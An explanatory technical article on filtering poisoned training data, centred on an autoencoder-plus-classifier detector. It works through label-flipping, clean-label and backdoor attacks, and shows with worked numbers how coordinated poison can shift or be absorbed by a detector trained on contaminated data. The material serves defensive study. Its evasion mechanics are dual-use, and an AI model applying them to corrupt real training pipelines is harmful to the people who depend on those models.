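# Detecting poisoned training data with autoencoders and classifiers when the detector itself may be poisoned

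## What is data poisoning, and what does a detector look for?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them makes mistakes. These examples are called *poison*. One common defence is to filter the data before training. A *detector*, which may be a simple rule or a model, scores how suspicious each example looks and discards the most suspicious ones. The *target model*, the model the defender wants to use, then trains on the rest.

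Spam filtering is a small and fairly realistic example. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter, in an organisation that retrains it about once a week on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email the staff can therefore contribute training data. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but could not control the header, and every attack message was correctly labelled "spam" in the training set.

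That sounds harmless. But SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, so spam stuffed with everyday words pushes the scores of those words up. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "meeting" occurs in 5 of the first and 60 of the second. Its raw spam score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.08. Add 100 spam messages that contain the word and the score rises to about 0.63. Nelson and colleagues did this with a whole dictionary at once, and found that 101 attack messages against 10,000 ordinary ones left a filter that most users would gain nothing from keeping. (The figure of 1% makes the attack look lighter than it was. At 2%, the attack messages held more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.)

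### What attackers are after

The dictionary attack lowers the filter's overall accuracy until the victim stops using it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this *availability poisoning*. Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack that targets a particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid can send that customer spam full of the names of the rival, its products and its staff. In tests on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

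An attacker can also target one class. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) raised a classifier's error on handwritten 8s from about 20% to 50% by poisoning less than 4% of the training data, with little effect on the other digits. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker wants the model to behave normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the *trigger*.

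NIST points out that a general loss of accuracy shows up in metrics that operators usually monitor. But a model that fails only on one chosen photograph, or only when the trigger appears, can have normal test accuracy. For these attacks, researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the trained model gives the output the attacker wanted. For example, in *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) add the trigger to test images from other classes and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class.

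### What attackers change

A training example for a classifier consists of features (for an image, its pixel values) and a label. Detection depends on which part the attacker changes, because a detector that examines only pixels cannot detect a changed label.

A *label-flipping attack* changes only the labels in the training data. For example, the attacker labels an image of a handwritten 7 as a 1. This takes little skill, though NIST notes that the attacker may need a large share of the data to lower overall accuracy this way.

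An *optimal attack* flips an image's label and then alters its pixels to increase the classifier's error. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They took a 7, labelled it 1, and trained the classifier with it included. Then they computed which small change to the pixels would most increase the error on held-out images, made that change, retrained, and repeated until the error stopped rising. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened, and the digit came to resemble a 1. In their example runs, adding one such image to 100 genuine ones raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Despite the attack's name, the search finds only a local optimum, and it optimises for damage to the classifier, not for how noticeable the altered image is.

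Biggio and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that the attacker may not control the labels. In NIST's example, people submit suspicious files to a malware database, but anti-virus software labels them as malicious or benign. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the term *semi-optimal attack* for one in which the attacker optimises the features but keeps the original label, so a distorted 4 still enters the data as a 4.

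A *clean-label attack* leaves the label unchanged too, and keeps the changes to the image so small that a person would find nothing wrong. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, count the attack as a success if the trained model puts one chosen test image in the wrong class. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates the method with an airplane that the attacker wants the model to classify as a frog. A neural network represents an image x internally as φ(x), the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The attacker alters the pixels of several frog pictures, within a tight limit, to shrink the distance ‖φ(frog) − φ(airplane)‖. The pictures still look like correctly labeled frogs to a person, but their internal representations are now close to the airplane's. Training shifts the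 boundary between the classes to keep these frogs on the frog side, which puts the airplane on that side as well.

The standard backdoor attack changes both the input and its label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the attacker pastes a small red square into a few training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model recognises a horse correctly, but calls the same horse a dog once someone adds the square. NIST describes clean-label versions of the attack as more realistic but says they need more poisoned data.

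Human reviewers seem to catch most poisoned examples with wrong labels but miss most of those in which only the pixels were changed. Zeng and colleagues tested 48 professional data labellers on 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs, each set poisoned at 10% by a different attack. The labellers missed about 8% of the examples in which only the label was wrong, about 11% of those with both label and pixels altered, and more than 86% of those with only the pixels altered. Guessing would have missed about 90%. The study used one collection of low-resolution images, and the labellers might have done better with sharper pictures. Human review is also costly on a dataset of any size.

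### Filtering before training

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out the usual automatic procedure. One of the simplest detectors they consider measures how far an example lies from the average of its class. Applied to images of handwritten 4s and 0s, it works like this:

1. Fit the detector. From the whole training set, poison included, the defender computes the average of all images labelled 4 and the average of all images labelled 0.
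2. Score every example. The score s(x, y) of an image x with label y is the distance from x to the average image for y.
3. Set a cut-off τ for each class, for example at the point that leaves the most distant 5% beyond it.
4. Remove every example whose score reaches the cut-off.
5. Train the target model on the rest.

More elaborate detectors mostly replace the first two steps, but the cut-off is hard to choose for all of them. A defender who always discards 5% of the data will throw away good examples when there has been no attack, and will leave poison behind when the attacker has contributed 10%.

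The procedure only helps if poison scores higher than clean data. It plausibly should, because poison that closely resembles clean data will not move the model much, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to place it further away. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) reports that optimal attacks on linear classifiers did more damage as the poison moved away from the genuine examples. In distinguishing handwritten 7s from 1s, poison equal to 20% of the training set raised the error from 0.037 to 0.391, and filtering by distance brought it back to about 0.07.

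The same experiments also show where the argument gives out. On a spam dataset with an error of 0.112 before any attack, Paudice and colleagues compared the optimal attack with random label flips, again at 20% poison:

| Attack | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Random label flips | 0.180 | 0.149 |

Label flipping, the cruder attack, did less harm than the more sophisticated attack when the classifier was undefended, but more harm when it was defended. A flipped example is a genuine email with the wrong label, so it lies closer to the other genuine emails and is harder to detect.

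The idea that poison looks unusual is an assumption that mostly fits attackers who ignore the filter. Koh and colleagues showed that carefully coordinated poison can look normal point by point. Khaddaj and colleagues went further for backdoors, concluding that a trigger is just another feature of the data and that no detector can pick it out without some further assumption about what clean data or attacks are like. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection, kept the label "cat", and got a model that leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Cats in hats are uncommon, but the label "cat" is still correct. In the same collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture can push a model towards the answer "tennis ball" even though nobody has tampered with the training data.

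### Two ways to score an example

Distance from an average is a crude measure for images, because two good images of a 4 can differ in most of their pixels. Neural networks provide two more precise measures, and CAE, the detector that Razmi and Xiong built, uses both.

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Its first half, the encoder, turns an image x of, say, 784 pixels into a shorter list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, turns that list back into an image x′. The *reconstruction error* is the distance between the two:

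RE(x) = ‖x − x′‖

The simplest way to measure that distance is to add up the absolute differences pixel by pixel, so a three-pixel image (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) rebuilt as (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) has an error of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to make the average error over the training images small. Neither the error calculation nor the training uses the images' labels. The compressed list has no room for every detail of every image, so the network keeps the error lowest by capturing what many images share, such as the usual strokes of a 4. An image that departs from the shared pattern tends to come back distorted, with a large error.

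A *classifier* takes an input and gives a probability for each possible label. To train it, one needs a number for how badly it did on an example, and the usual choice is *cross-entropy loss*. If the classifier gives probability p to the label recorded in the data, the loss is

L = −log p

with the natural logarithm. Suppose a classifier looks at an image of a 7 and gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.05 to "1". If the recorded label is 7, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. If someone has flipped the label to 1, the loss on the very same image is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Training lowers the average loss, and afterwards a high loss on a particular example means that its label does not fit what the classifier has learned from the others. That may be because an attacker changed the label. It may equally be an honest mistake in labelling, or a 7 in terrible handwriting.

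### Counting a detector's mistakes

Take 110 training examples, 10 of them poison. A detector removes 12, and 9 of those turn out to be poison. *Precision* is the share of removed examples that were poison, 9/12 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the poison that the detector removed, 9/10 = 0.90. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

It reaches 1 only when the detector removes all of the poison and nothing else. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a useless detector that removes nothing still classifies 100 of the 110 examples (91%) correctly.

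F1 is also limited because it treats the two kinds of mistake symmetrically and every piece of poison as equally important. In the example, the defender has lost 3 good examples out of 100 and let 1 piece of poison through. Losing the good examples probably does not matter, but the missed poison might matter a lot if it resembles the single image that Biggio and colleagues used to do their damage. Razmi and Xiong similarly point out that missed poison can harm linear classifiers much more than discarding clean data does, so they also report the target model's accuracy after filtering.

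Reconstruction error and classification loss both measure how far an example departs from a pattern, which the detector has to learn from data that are mostly or entirely clean. Paudice and colleagues had a *base set*, a small set of trusted examples, and warned that without one an attacker can poison the detector as well. A defender who has only the suspect data can't get clean data to train the detector without first finding the poison.

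## How do an autoencoder and a classifier together score suspicious data?

CAE's design comes largely from *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence against a different kind of attack. *MagNet* used autoencoders to catch *adversarial examples* before they reached the classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The training data can be clean, because the attacker changes only the inputs the model receives after training.

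MagNet is based on the idea that genuine images of handwritten digits make up a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. An autoencoder trained only on genuine digits should therefore give most other inputs a large reconstruction error. MagNet needs only genuine images for training, unlike an earlier detector that trained on examples of known attacks and did poorly against attacks that worked differently.

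Reconstruction error can miss small but well-chosen changes, so MagNet has a second test that uses the classifier it protects. The classifier processes both the input x and the autoencoder's rebuilt version x′. Meng and Chen compared the two resulting sets of probabilities using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages how far each set lies from the midpoint between them. For a genuine image, x and x′ are nearly the same and the probabilities barely change. If they go from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), for example, the divergence is about 0.0005. If they go from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.20, 0.80), the divergence is about 0.28, even if no pixel has changed much.

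MagNet rejects an input if its score on any test exceeds that test's cut-off. An autoencoder called the *reformer* rebuilds each image that passes, which should remove some of the attacker's changes, and the classifier receives the rebuilt image. Meng and Chen set the cut-offs using clean images that they had kept out of training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they allowed each test to reject at most five of 5,000 such images (0.1%).

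On MNIST, MagNet lowered accuracy on normal images only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.1%. It rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the images from one strong attack that had reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy on normal images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, and MagNet rejected or correctly classified between 77.5% and 93.7% of the images from three versions of the same attack. The attacker in these tests did not know the defence's parameters, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon challenged the results.

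### Checking training data instead of test inputs

MagNet needs clean data to train the autoencoder and the classifier and to set the cut-offs. A defender who is filtering training data may have no clean data for any of this. The trusted classifier is the most obvious gap, since the defender is filtering the data in order to train one.

Razmi and Xiong noticed that a defender checking training data has an advantage over one checking test images, because every training example comes with a label. The defender can check whether that label fits the image. MagNet doesn't use labels, so it would miss a label flip.

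A defender can also score the whole training set first and then look for a group of examples whose scores differ from the rest, whereas a defence for test inputs has to accept or reject each image as it arrives.

### How CAE is built and trained

CAE replaces the missing trusted classifier with one that it trains itself, as part of the autoencoder. For a single image x with recorded label y, the calculation runs as follows:

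1. The encoder turns x into a compressed form z.
2. The decoder rebuilds the image from z, which gives the reconstruction error, RE.
3. A small classifier also takes z and predicts the label. Checking the prediction against y gives the classification loss, L.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the classifier together to reduce the sum of RE + L over all the training examples.

Razmi and Xiong's autoencoder, adapted from MagNet, is very small. For MNIST, the encoder has two layers, each with three filters that examine 3×3 patches of pixels, and it halves the image's height and width between the layers. With those dimensions, z holds 588 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the original, so the compression is mild. The whole autoencoder has only about 300 adjustable weights, which probably limits what it can learn more than the size of z does. The classifier's main layer has 128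 units and about 75,000 weights. A network of that size could memorise odd examples, so during training Razmi and Xiong used the common technique of randomly switching off some of the numbers, in this case a quarter of those going into the layer and half of those coming out.

Other researchers had already trained an autoencoder first and then trained a classifier on the compressed forms it produced. With separate training, the labels have no influence on what the encoder keeps. A 4 and a 9 may differ only in the few pixels that close the top of the 9, and losing those pixels raises the reconstruction error only slightly. When both parts train together, losing them also raises the classification loss, so training pushes the encoder to keep them.

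Joint training also has a drawback, because the two tasks share z but may require it to encode different information. Razmi and Xiong found that classification improves sooner than reconstruction, which is one reason CAE+ uses a second autoencoder. They did not test a two-stage version of their detector, so how much joint training helps is unknown.

### Combining the two errors

After training, CAE gives each example a single score:

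Error(x) = a·RE(x) + (1 − a)·L(x)

The weight a ranges from 0, where only the classification loss counts, to 1, where only the reconstruction error counts.

The two errors need to be on comparable scales before they are combined. Suppose the rebuilt image is off by an average of 0.05 per pixel. Summed over 784 pixels, the reconstruction error is about 39, while the mislabelled 7 in the earlier example had a loss of only 3.0. Without rescaling, the reconstruction error would dominate the combined score. Razmi and Xiong normalised the reconstruction error, but their wording leaves it unclear whether they also normalised the loss.

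In the following invented example both errors run from 0 to 1, and a = 0.66, the value that Razmi and Xiong recommend.

| Example | RE | L | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Label flipped | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.372 |
| Features altered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.530 |
| Poison close to clean data | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.140 |

The flipped example scores 0.66 × 0.10 + 0.34 × 0.90 = 0.372. Reconstruction error (RE) alone would not separate it from the clean example, since both have an RE of 0.10. With the loss included, its score is more than four times the clean example's. The example with altered features already stands out on reconstruction error.

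The poison in the last row is hard to detect because its RE of 0.15 is barely above the 0.10 of clean data, and adding the loss hardly helps because that is low too. Combining the two errors mainly helps the detector catch poison that has a high RE or a high loss.

Razmi and Xiong saw a similar pattern when they plotted the two errors for handwritten 4s and 0s. These plots, and the tests of the weight and the cut-off below, used CAE+, which takes its reconstruction error from the second autoencoder. Flipped examples had ordinary reconstruction errors but much larger losses. Poison from the semi-optimal attack, which changes the features and keeps the label, stood out most on reconstruction error, but some of it had low values for both errors and fell among the clean data.

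They explain that for most of the semi-optimal poison, the attacker's search got stuck early and left the images almost unchanged. Those examples also did little damage to the target model, so missing them hardly mattered. But when an attacker keeps the changes small on purpose, as in the clean-label attack with the frogs and the airplane, the poison may be just as hard to detect and still work.

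### Where the weight comes from

The weight determines which attacks the detector catches well. With a = 0.9, the score of the flipped example in the table drops from 0.372 to 0.18, not far above the inconspicuous poison at 0.147. With a = 0.3, it rises to 0.66, but the score of the example with altered features falls from 0.530 to 0.35.

Razmi and Xiong ran the detector with many values of a, the weight on reconstruction error, and calculated the F1 score for each attack. Higher values helped against semi-optimal poison, while flipped labels and optimal attacks needed more weight on the classification loss. Razmi and Xiong chose 0.66, where F1 was high for all the attacks they tried. At that value, reconstruction error counts about twice as much as classification loss.

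Nobody can calculate F1 without knowing which examples are poisoned. Razmi and Xiong knew because they had poisoned the data themselves. They accept that a defender will not know the type of attack and recommend choosing the value of a in advance with all the types in mind, but that still means tuning it on known attacks. A defender could do something similar by flipping some labels and checking which values of a catch them. This would give some idea of how well the detector handles label flips, but no idea of how well it handles a new attack.

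A weight of 0.66 also may not suit other data, because its effect depends on how the two errors are scaled and how widely each varies among clean examples. Photographs are harder to reconstruct than digits, and if the reconstruction errors of clean photographs vary more, the same weight will flag more of them.

### Choosing a cut-off without clean data

Deciding which examples to remove requires a cut-off for their scores. MagNet sets its cut-off using clean images, and so does *AutoDetect* (2025), a more recent detector that looks for poisoned patches in photographs. Razmi Marani (2023), in *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks*, points out that under a poisoning attack the defender has no clean images to use for this.

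One alternative is to guess the number of poisoned examples, K, and remove the K highest scorers. Even a perfect ranking can then give poor results. Take 100 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, and suppose that every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one:

| Guess K | Poison removed | Clean examples removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 |
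| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |

The detector is equally good in every row, and only the guess changes. A defender usually has little to base that guess on, because the attacker decides how much poison to add.

Razmi and Xiong instead split the scores with a *Gaussian mixture model*. This treats the scores as a blend of bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre, spread and share of the examples. The technique was already familiar from work on accidental labelling mistakes, and the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how researchers fit two such curves to a classifier's losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. The fitting works like this:

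1. Start with a rough guess at two curves, one for low scores and one for high scores.
2. Assign: for each example, calculate the probability that its score came from the high curve.
3. Re-estimate: work out the centre, spread and share of each curve again, counting each example in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the curves stop moving.

The probability in step 2 compares the heights of the two curves at the score s, after multiplying each by its share of the data:

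P(high | s) = π₁N₁(s) / (π₀N₀(s) + π₁N₁(s))

Here N₀ and N₁ are the heights of the low and high curves, and π₀ and π₁ are their shares. Suppose the procedure settles on a low curve centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03 and 90% of the examples, and a high curve centred on 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the other 10%. The flipped example from earlier, with a score of 0.372, then belongs to the high curve almost certainly. A score of 0.20 has a probability of about 28%, and a score of 0.21 about 61%. The cut-off therefore falls just below 0.21, and nobody had to choose it or guess K. (The inconspicuous poison, at 0.140, has a probability below 0.1% and stays in the data.)

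Razmi and Xiong fit the two curves to the scores of the detector's training data. They then run new suspect examples through the detector and the fitted curves, and train the target model on those that fall in the low-scoring group.

The comparison of the two methods used handwritten 4s and 0s, with 10 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Removing the top K scorers gave an F1 close to 1 at K = 10 for label flips, optimal attacks and a mixture of attacks, but F1 was lower at smaller or larger K. The mixture model nearly matched the best K in each case without needing the amount of poison as an input. For semi-optimal attacks, neither method reached a high F1 because so much of that poison was almost unchanged. Both methods still did better than a detector that measures distance from the class average.

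This is a good result for the mixture model, since a real defender could only guess K = 10 by luck. But there were always ten poisoned examples to find, and most were easy to tell apart from the clean data. The method has more trouble when either condition doesn't hold.

### When the scores do not form two groups

If nobody has attacked, the scores should form one group, but a model with two curves will still fit two. According to scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, the standard algorithm always uses every curve it has, and choosing the right number requires held-out data or a statistical criterion. The curve over the higher scores will probably cover the genuine examples that are hardest to rebuild or classify, such as badly handwritten digits, and the defender will then remove them as poison.

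*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) ran into the same difficulty with a different detector, which sorts a network's internal representations of the training examples into two clusters. It produces two clusters even when the data are clean, so the method needs another step to judge whether either cluster is poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one possible check, comparing the sizes of the clusters. Razmi and Xiong describe no such step for CAE. Their procedure has some protection if the curves come from older data that contained poison, since a clean new batch would then mostly fall under the low curve. A defender whose data have always been clean doesn't have this protection.

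Statistical criteria for choosing the number of curves may not solve this either. They compare the fit of one curve with that of two, with a penalty for the extra curve. But clean scores are often lopsided, with most examples near zero and a long tail of awkward ones, and two bell curves can fit such scores much better than one. The criterion may then favour two curves even though there is only one kind of data. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) found that beta distributions, which can be lopsided, fitted the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples better than bell curves did. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) found the same for text. Both papers dealt with wrong labels rather than poison in general, but CAE's score includes the same sort of loss, so beta distributions would be worth trying there.

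Overlap between clean and poisoned scores is a problem even when there is plenty of poison. A genuine 4 in terrible handwriting might have a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.45. At a = 0.66 its score is 0.318, well over the cut-off of 0.21 and close to the flipped example's 0.372. Raising the cut-off to keep this example would let through poison with slightly lower scores. No cut-off can fix this, because the score itself does not distinguish such examples from poison.

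Some newer work on wrong labels adds a third curve for doubtful cases. *LiNC* (2026), a method for correcting labels, uses one curve each for clean, ambiguous and wrong labels, because with two curves it changed many correct labels in preliminary experiments. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) also has a middle curve, for examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn. In a poison detector, a middle group would separate examples that a person should review from those that are safe to discard automatically. It could also mislead when several attacks happen at once. In the invented table, flipped labels score about 0.37 and altered features about 0.53, so a middle curve might fit the flipped labels and make them look merely difficult.

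*BadLabel* (2023) uses a variant of the mixture model to check whether the split is reliable. If the model takes a long time to fit the losses, the method treats clean and wrong labels as impossible to tell apart by loss. A defender could run a similar check on CAE's scores before deleting anything, though it would only show that the split is unreliable, not which data is poisoned.

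## What happens when the detector learns from poisoned data?

A detector that learns from a contaminated dataset may come to treat the poison as normal. Koh and colleagues set out the problem formally. Let D_c be the clean examples and D_p the poison. The defender has only the combined set, D_c ∪ D_p, and fits the detector to all of it:

β = B(D_c ∪ D_p)

The detector uses a procedure B to learn β from the data. For example, β could be the average image of each class or the weights of a network. The score of each example, s_β(x, y), depends on β.

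The attacker chooses D_p, up to a maximum number of examples, to maximize the target model's error. Poison that survives the filter harms the target model when that model trains on it. By then, the poison has already changed β, which changes how the detector scores every example, including the poison itself.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) distinguishes *fixed* defences, whose rules do not depend on the poison, from *data-dependent* defences, whose rules do. A text filter that accepts only documents made up of approved words is fixed, so the attacker can only look for harmful documents that pass it. Against a data-dependent defence, the attacker can also add examples intended to change what passes. CAE is data-dependent whenever the defender trains it on the suspect data.

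### How far poison can move an average

If a dataset has 100 clean examples, each a single number, with an average of 0, adding 10 poisoned examples that all equal 11 raises the average of the whole set to 110/110 = 1.

Suppose the defender removes every example more than 10.5 from the average. The defender would remove the poison at 11 if they used the true average. But the poison is only 10 from the estimated average, so it stays. The defender also removes a clean example at −10, because it is 11 from the estimated average.

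More generally, suppose the attacker adds ε poisoned examples for every clean one and puts them all on the same side of the true average, at distance d from it. The estimated average moves towards them, so they end up only d/(1 + ε) away from it. If the cut-off is r, the attacker can place poison as far as (1 + ε)r from the true average. That is 1.05r with 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, and 1.3r with 30. Equal amounts of poison on opposite sides would cancel out and leave the average where it was.

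Steinhardt and colleagues found that an extra 5% of room usually makes little difference. They studied a filter that combines two rules. The *sphere* rule removes examples too far from their class average. The *slab* rule considers only an example's position along the line that joins the two class averages, and removes examples too far along it in either direction. They compared a version of the filter that uses the true averages, which no real defender has, with one that estimates them from the poisoned data.

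Trying out a list of attacks would have shown only how the filter copes with those attacks, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on the damage any attack could do. For a fixed filter and a model with weights θ, the limit is

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss on any example that passes the filter

Among the examples that pass the detector, their algorithm finds the one on which the current model does worst, adjusts the model to handle it better, and repeats. The lowest value of U it reaches is the limit on the damage, and the examples it found make up an attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit, the limit is a good estimate of the worst possible damage. The calculation assumes that the training data represent the test data well and that discarding some clean outliers hardly changes the model.

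| Data | Averages used | Poison added, relative to clean data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | True | 30% | At most 4% in the attacks tried, 7% guaranteed |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | True | 30% | At most 4% in the attacks tried, 10% guaranteed |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Estimated | 30% | 40% |
| Film reviews | True | 3% | 23%, up from 12% |

Steinhardt and colleagues could certify that both image datasets were resilient to up to 5% poison, even when the filter used averages estimated from the poisoned data. At 30% poison, a classifier trained on the data that passed the same filter was wrong 40% of the time, on a task where random guessing is wrong 50% of the time.

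The extra distance, a factor of about 1.3, seems too small to explain the whole jump from 4% to 40%. The slab rule probably contributes. Poison that moves the two averages also turns the line between them, and an example can be far from the clean data in another direction without being far along that line.

Clean averages are not always enough to protect a model. On the film reviews, 3% poison nearly doubled the error even though the filter was uncorrupted. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which gave the attacker more room to add damaging points that did not look like outliers.

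### How an autoencoder learns the poison

An autoencoder can absorb poison more completely than an average can. The effect is easiest to calculate for a *linear autoencoder*, which compresses and rebuilds its input using only weighted sums. If training minimises the squared reconstruction error, the network keeps the k directions in which the data vary most and discards the others. (A direction is a fixed combination of pixels, such as the one that makes a digit lean to the right.) One of the detectors that Koh and colleagues studied works in nearly the same way, scoring each example by the length of the part that lies outside the kept directions.

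Now suppose that the clean data hardly vary in one of the discarded directions, where their variance is s² = 0.01. The least variable of the kept directions has a variance of 0.5. The attacker copies some clean examples, shifts each copy by a distance r along the discarded direction, and adds the copies to the data. If they make up a share p of the final dataset, the variance in that direction becomes

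s² + p(1 − p)r²

The first term is the small spread within each group, and the second comes from the gap between the groups. Once their sum exceeds 0.5, the poisoned direction varies more than the weakest kept direction, so the autoencoder keeps the poisoned direction instead.

With r = 2, this happens when 4p(1 − p) is more than 0.49, which means above about 14% poison. With r = 4, it happens above about 3%.

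At r = 2, the detector fails suddenly between 14% and 15% poison. At 14%, it still works well because the discarded direction adds about 3 to the squared error of a typical poisoned example and about 0.1 to that of a clean one. At 15%, the autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly and discards the one with a variance of 0.5, which adds the same average error to clean and poisoned examples. Because the poison is otherwise a copy of clean data, the two groups now have the same distribution of scores, and neither a cut-off nor a mixture model can separate them.

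Poison further from the clean data needs a smaller share of the training data because training minimises the total error, and an autoencoder reduces that total most by learning to rebuild whatever it currently rebuilds worst, provided there is enough of it. An autoencoder trained only on clean data would catch the more distant poison more easily, since its squared error would be about 16 at r = 4, compared with 4 at r = 2. The attacker can't keep moving the poison further away, because pixels have a fixed range and a simple check would catch values outside it.

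### Why scattered poison is harder to absorb

In the example, all the poison pointed in the same direction. Suppose the attacker instead spreads the same 3% evenly over ten discarded directions, still at r = 4. Each direction gets a tenth of the poison, which raises its variance to only about 0.06, far below the 0.5 needed for the autoencoder to learn it. So the autoencoder still discards all ten directions, and the poisoned examples still have large reconstruction errors. The attacker would need about 31% poison to make the autoencoder learn all ten.

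Scattering the poison makes it harder for a linear autoencoder to learn only if the poison is spread across different directions. Poison split evenly between opposite sides of one direction doesn't change the average, but it still adds variance along that direction, so the autoencoder learns it as readily as poison placed all on one side.

Accidental errors tend to be scattered, because a smudged scan and a broken sensor have little in common. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are well suited to such independent anomalies, but that an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples. They give the example of a detector that measures the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour. A few poisoned examples placed close together will look normal to this detector, even if they are far from all the other data, because they are one another's nearest neighbours.

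Coordinating the poisoned points need not weaken the attack. For two common kinds of binary linear classifier, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can put all the poison at just two points and do as much damage as by spreading it out.

CAE's other score, the classification loss, has the same weakness. Imagine a group of images that the classifier cannot tell apart, say 7s with a bar through the stem, and an attacker who relabels a share q of them as 1s. The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives a probability of q to "1" and 1 − q to "7" for every image in the group. A flipped example then has a loss of −log q, and a correctly labelled one has −log(1 − q):

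| Share flipped within the group | Loss of a flipped example | Loss of a correct example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Past the halfway point, the detector would remove the correct labels and keep the flipped ones. The attacker needs a majority only within the group. If barred 7s make up 5% of all the 7s, flipping 4% of the 7s is enough to reach the last row, while the same number of flips spread at random over all the 7s would leave each with a high loss. (A classifier large enough to memorise individual images could give even scattered flips a low loss, if it trains for long enough.)

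CAE's weighted sum of the two errors doesn't help here, because both may be low for coordinated poison.

### What happens in larger networks

Real autoencoders are not linear, and few switch from one pattern to another at an exact percentage, but experiments still show that poisoned data harms them substantially. Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, tested six neural detectors for attacks on computer networks, including a plain autoencoder. They mixed real attack traffic into training data meant to contain only normal traffic, and kept the proportions in the test data the same. The detectors got significantly worse as contamination rose.

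Nkashama and colleagues used labelled data to choose the cut-off with the best F1 score each time, so a badly placed cut-off is unlikely to be the main cause. The detectors' scores must have become less informative. The attack traffic was unaltered, so an attacker who designed traffic to mislead the detectors might do more harm with the same amount.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) also observed in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that an autoencoder trained on contaminated data may rebuild the anomalies well enough that their losses no longer stand out. However, over the first ten rounds of training, the similarity between many anomalies and their rebuilt versions tended to fluctuate in an unusual way. They used this pattern to clean the training data, which improved the F1 score of the detectors trained afterwards by 11.2% on average.

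The method kept at least 90% of the normal examples, but it was not effective when contamination was high. It also wrongly flagged examples in clean datasets as anomalies. As with the network traffic, the tests used ordinary anomalies, not poison designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew that the defender was watching the first ten rounds could try to design poison that the autoencoder learns early.

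### When the trusted examples are not clean

A defender can avoid fitting the detector to suspect data by using a base set, if it really is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when some poison gets into it. They took five existing defences that rely on a base set and do different jobs:

- A *frequency detector* looks for traces of a backdoor trigger in the fine patterns of an image.
- *MNTD* examines a finished model and judges whether it contains a backdoor.
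- *Neural Cleanse* and *I-BAU* try to remove a backdoor from a model that already has one.
- *MW-Net* trains a model on data with wrong labels, and gives less weight to examples that seem unhelpful.
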